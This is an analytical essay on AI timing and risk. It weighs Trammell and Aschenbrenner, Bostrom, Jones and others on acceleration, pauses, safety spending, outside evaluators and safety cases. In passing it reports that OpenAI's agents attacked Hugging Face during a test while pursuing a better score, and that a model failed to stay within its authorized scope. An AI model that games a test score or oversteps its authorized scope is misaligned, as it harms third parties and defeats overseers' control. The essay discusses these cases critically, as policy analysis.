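Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that concern for humanity's survival should usually lead people to speed technology up. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. If civilization will pass through every level of technology once, moving faster means spending less time at the dangerous ones. A stage with a 0.1% yearly risk adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk if it lasts 20 years and about 1 if it lasts 10.

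This helps only if the danger eventually falls towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect a fall. As people get richer, another television is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The risk therefore rises with technology at first and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In the model, this leads to long-term survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough.

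In one simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%, and a sudden 10-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. The 65% depends mostly on parameters they chose for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

Their result is about speeding up all technology together, whereas a delay of frontier AI affects one technology. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the speed of everything. They also give a case in which acceleration can lower the chance of long-term survival to zero. In this case, danger rises with technology, but safety measures improve at a fixed pace over time, however fast technology moves. People who want to slow AI down believe something similar, that alignment research needs time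 and that faster AI progress won't produce solutions proportionately sooner.

The model also has to change if the danger comes from introducing a new technology rather than from living with it. If each new system is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, pulling sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never pulling would. But going faster does raise the total risk if experiments are more dangerous when rushed. For example, 10 experiments that each carry a 0.1% risk when done one a year carry a total risk of about 1%. If doing two in the same year carries a combined risk of 0.4%, doing all 10 in five years carries a total risk of about 2%. A passage from the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes the same point and adds that the safest rate of growth is still above zero if existing technology carries any risk.

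In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post, presents their work under the heading "Why faster may be safer". That heading is a fair summary for technology in general. It would be true of frontier AI only if living with today's dangers is riskier than rushing to introduce much more capable systems, which the model doesn't establish.

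### People who would die waiting

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest calculation, people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, and about 1,400 more if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

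That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom's threshold would fall to 33%, and if it added one year, to about 2.4%. Nobody has shown that AI can stop aging, so that claim deserves at least as much scrutiny as the claim that AI could kill everyone.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the danger over time and calculates how long to wait. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results when people value future years as much as present ones:

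| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Each reduction removes a share of the remaining risk. The longest waits come when research is slow but still useful, because there is no reason to wait if it achieves nothing and no need to wait long if it is very fast.

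These answers are much more impatient than the calculation about ruin, because Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. From their point of view, the danger of waiting isn't a 0.1% yearly chance that civilization ends but a yearly chance of about 2.5% that they themselves die. Put 2.5% into the formula for *b*, and a single year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers a 10% risk from AI by more than 2.3 percentage points. (This ignores the value of the year spent waiting, which is small compared with 1,400 years.)

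Someone who accepts the restricted principle would object that these deaths, though terrible, wouldn't end humanity, as extinction would. In a reply apparently by Bostrom in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't argue that his standpoint is the correct one. He left the calculation of how to minimize the risk of extinction for later work, and notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if future generations count.

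In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, the acceptable risk of extinction also depends on what people hope to gain. If AI only makes people richer, and each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, they should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which is probably more realistic, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even quite risk-averse people should accept about 25%. So longer lives are a much better argument for hurrying than economic growth.

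Bostrom's advice on timing is less reckless than you might expect from his 97% figure. He favors moving quickly until developers have a system capable of general human-level work, then pausing for months or a few years before they deploy it. Researchers would learn most at that stage, because they could experiment on the real system instead of guessing about it. The pause works only if the system is safe to keep and study. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so the most dangerous moment may come before the planned pause.

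### Spending on safety, and whether it could backfire

Governments can also spend money to reduce the risk without stopping AI development. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones calculates that if this risk is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified.

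In most of the scenarios he models, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing. That is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, Stanford GSB (2026) reports, and in some scenarios the best level of spending is above 20% of GDP. These results depend on the spending actually reducing the risk. With roughly 340 million Americans and a value of $10 million per life, one year's $310 billion would have to lower each person's risk of death by about 1 in 11,000 to be worth it. Nobody can measure a change that small directly, but it isn't a very demanding standard for a large research program.

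Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise find that people should spend heavily to reduce the risk. In some of their cases, a representative person would prefer never to develop transformative AI. Economists using ordinary cost-benefit methods can therefore recommend very strong precautions without a special rule for ruin.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work could make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A kind bystander should refuse, because the chalk will help her climb higher, and the fall will then kill her instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and failures get worse as it becomes more powerful, safety measures that postpone the first failure will make that failure more destructive. They define a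 failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't count.

One reply is that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, so that a serious failure never comes. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and because maintaining near-perfect control is much harder than causing damage. Another reply is that people could limit the damage when a failure comes. Two further replies are that people would learn from a serious failure and that AI's benefits outweigh it.

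The argument is weakest where it considers only the first failure. Suppose that without safety measures an early accident kills 10,000 people, developers carry on, and there is then a 20% chance of extinction. With safety measures there is no early accident, and the chance of extinction is 10%. The first failure is far worse with safety measures, but expected deaths among people alive today fall from about 1.6 billion to about 800 million. Forgoing safety measures is better only if the early accident would make people stop for good. That might happen, but nobody should rely on it, and forgoing the measures would mean leaving people to die in an accident that others knew how to prevent.

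Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't count against a pause, because a pause keeps AI systems at their current level of power. It counts against safety measures that make developers confident enough to build more powerful systems. This is a reason to check whether a safety program is reducing the danger or mainly helping a company move faster.

### The case against restraint

The investor Marc Andreessen is blunter than Bostrom. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of murder. This is a good objection to delaying a system that finds new drugs, but the restricted principle doesn't cover such a system. When applied to systems that could escape human control, the objection leaves out the people whom haste might kill. Andreessen leaves them out because he thinks AI isn't alive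 and so has no wish to harm anyone. But OpenAI's agents, which aren't alive, attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a better score.

In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, favors an "innovation principle", under which governments let new technologies go ahead and add safeguards where they prove necessary, because most innovations bring modest, reversible risks. Defenders of the restricted precautionary principle can agree with nearly all of this. They would apply a different rule only to irreversible harms, where the foundation's reason for waiting to see what goes wrong doesn't hold.

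The legal scholar John McGinnis raises a more serious objection in *Accelerating AI* (2010), arguing that a ban would be very hard to verify and would leave the technology to countries that ignored it. He thinks governments should support research into safe AI instead. *AI acceleration* reports Aschenbrenner's similar fear that China might reach superintelligence first and use it for authoritarian control. If that control became worldwide and permanent, it could itself count as ruin.

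Competition is a problem for any delay. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that an open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, but no pause followed. It adds that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-Max have since intensified the race. But this problem mainly affects a country or company that stops alone. If all sides are racing because they fear each other, they would all benefit from an agreement that each can verify. Verification is difficult, but it may be possible while the largest training runs still need enormous data centers.

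### Pauses, evaluators and safety cases in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

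Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training them again after further incidents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI has also proposed requiring developers to present a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

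These measures do different things:

| Measure | Who has to prove something? | What could people learn? | How long is the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of fixed length | Nobody | Only what researchers find out meanwhile | Until the date |
| Pause until a company trusts its safeguards | The company, to itself | Whether the safeguards work | Open-ended |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Nobody | How systems behave before release | Little or none |
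| Safety case before training continues | The developer, to a reviewer | Whatever the case requires it to test | Until the case succeeds |

A pause of fixed length guarantees only a delay, because it ends on schedule whether or not the problem has been fixed. Two weeks may be enough to repair a known fault, but the pause would end even if the repair failed. OpenAI's September pause is better in this respect because its end depends on safeguards, though OpenAI wants to resume and also decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

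Outside evaluators provide information, and they can do so without slowing progress much. The information is valuable only if someone acts on it, which does sometimes happen. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope.

A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The protection this gives depends on the tests. In an invented example, 10 of 100 planned training runs are dangerous. The reviewer's tests stop 8 of those 10 and wrongly stop 18 of the 90 safe runs. Of the 74 runs that go ahead, 2 are dangerous. The tests therefore delay 26 runs and reduce the share of dangerous runs from 10% of those planned to 2.7% of those that go ahead. A general pause would delay all 100 without showing which were dangerous.

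Weaker tests would give much less protection. In one of Bostrom's models, the chance that a system fails a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would almost never pass three tests in a row, but one with a 20% risk would do so about half the time. Three passes are far from proof of safety. Developers therefore have to state in a safety case how often a dangerous system would pass their tests, and someone else has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

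The US government has resisted making any of this compulsory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that the Trump administration revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI standards. In late September 2026 Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors but can't be enforced in court. The auditors might discover a danger, but the accord doesn't require a company to prove that a system is safe before training it further. Yet in June the government had suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, so it is willing to restrict AI when it sees a threat to national security. A requirement for safety cases would be less burdensome than a ban and need far less surveillance, but a company that complied with it alone could still lose ground to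 a rival that didn't.
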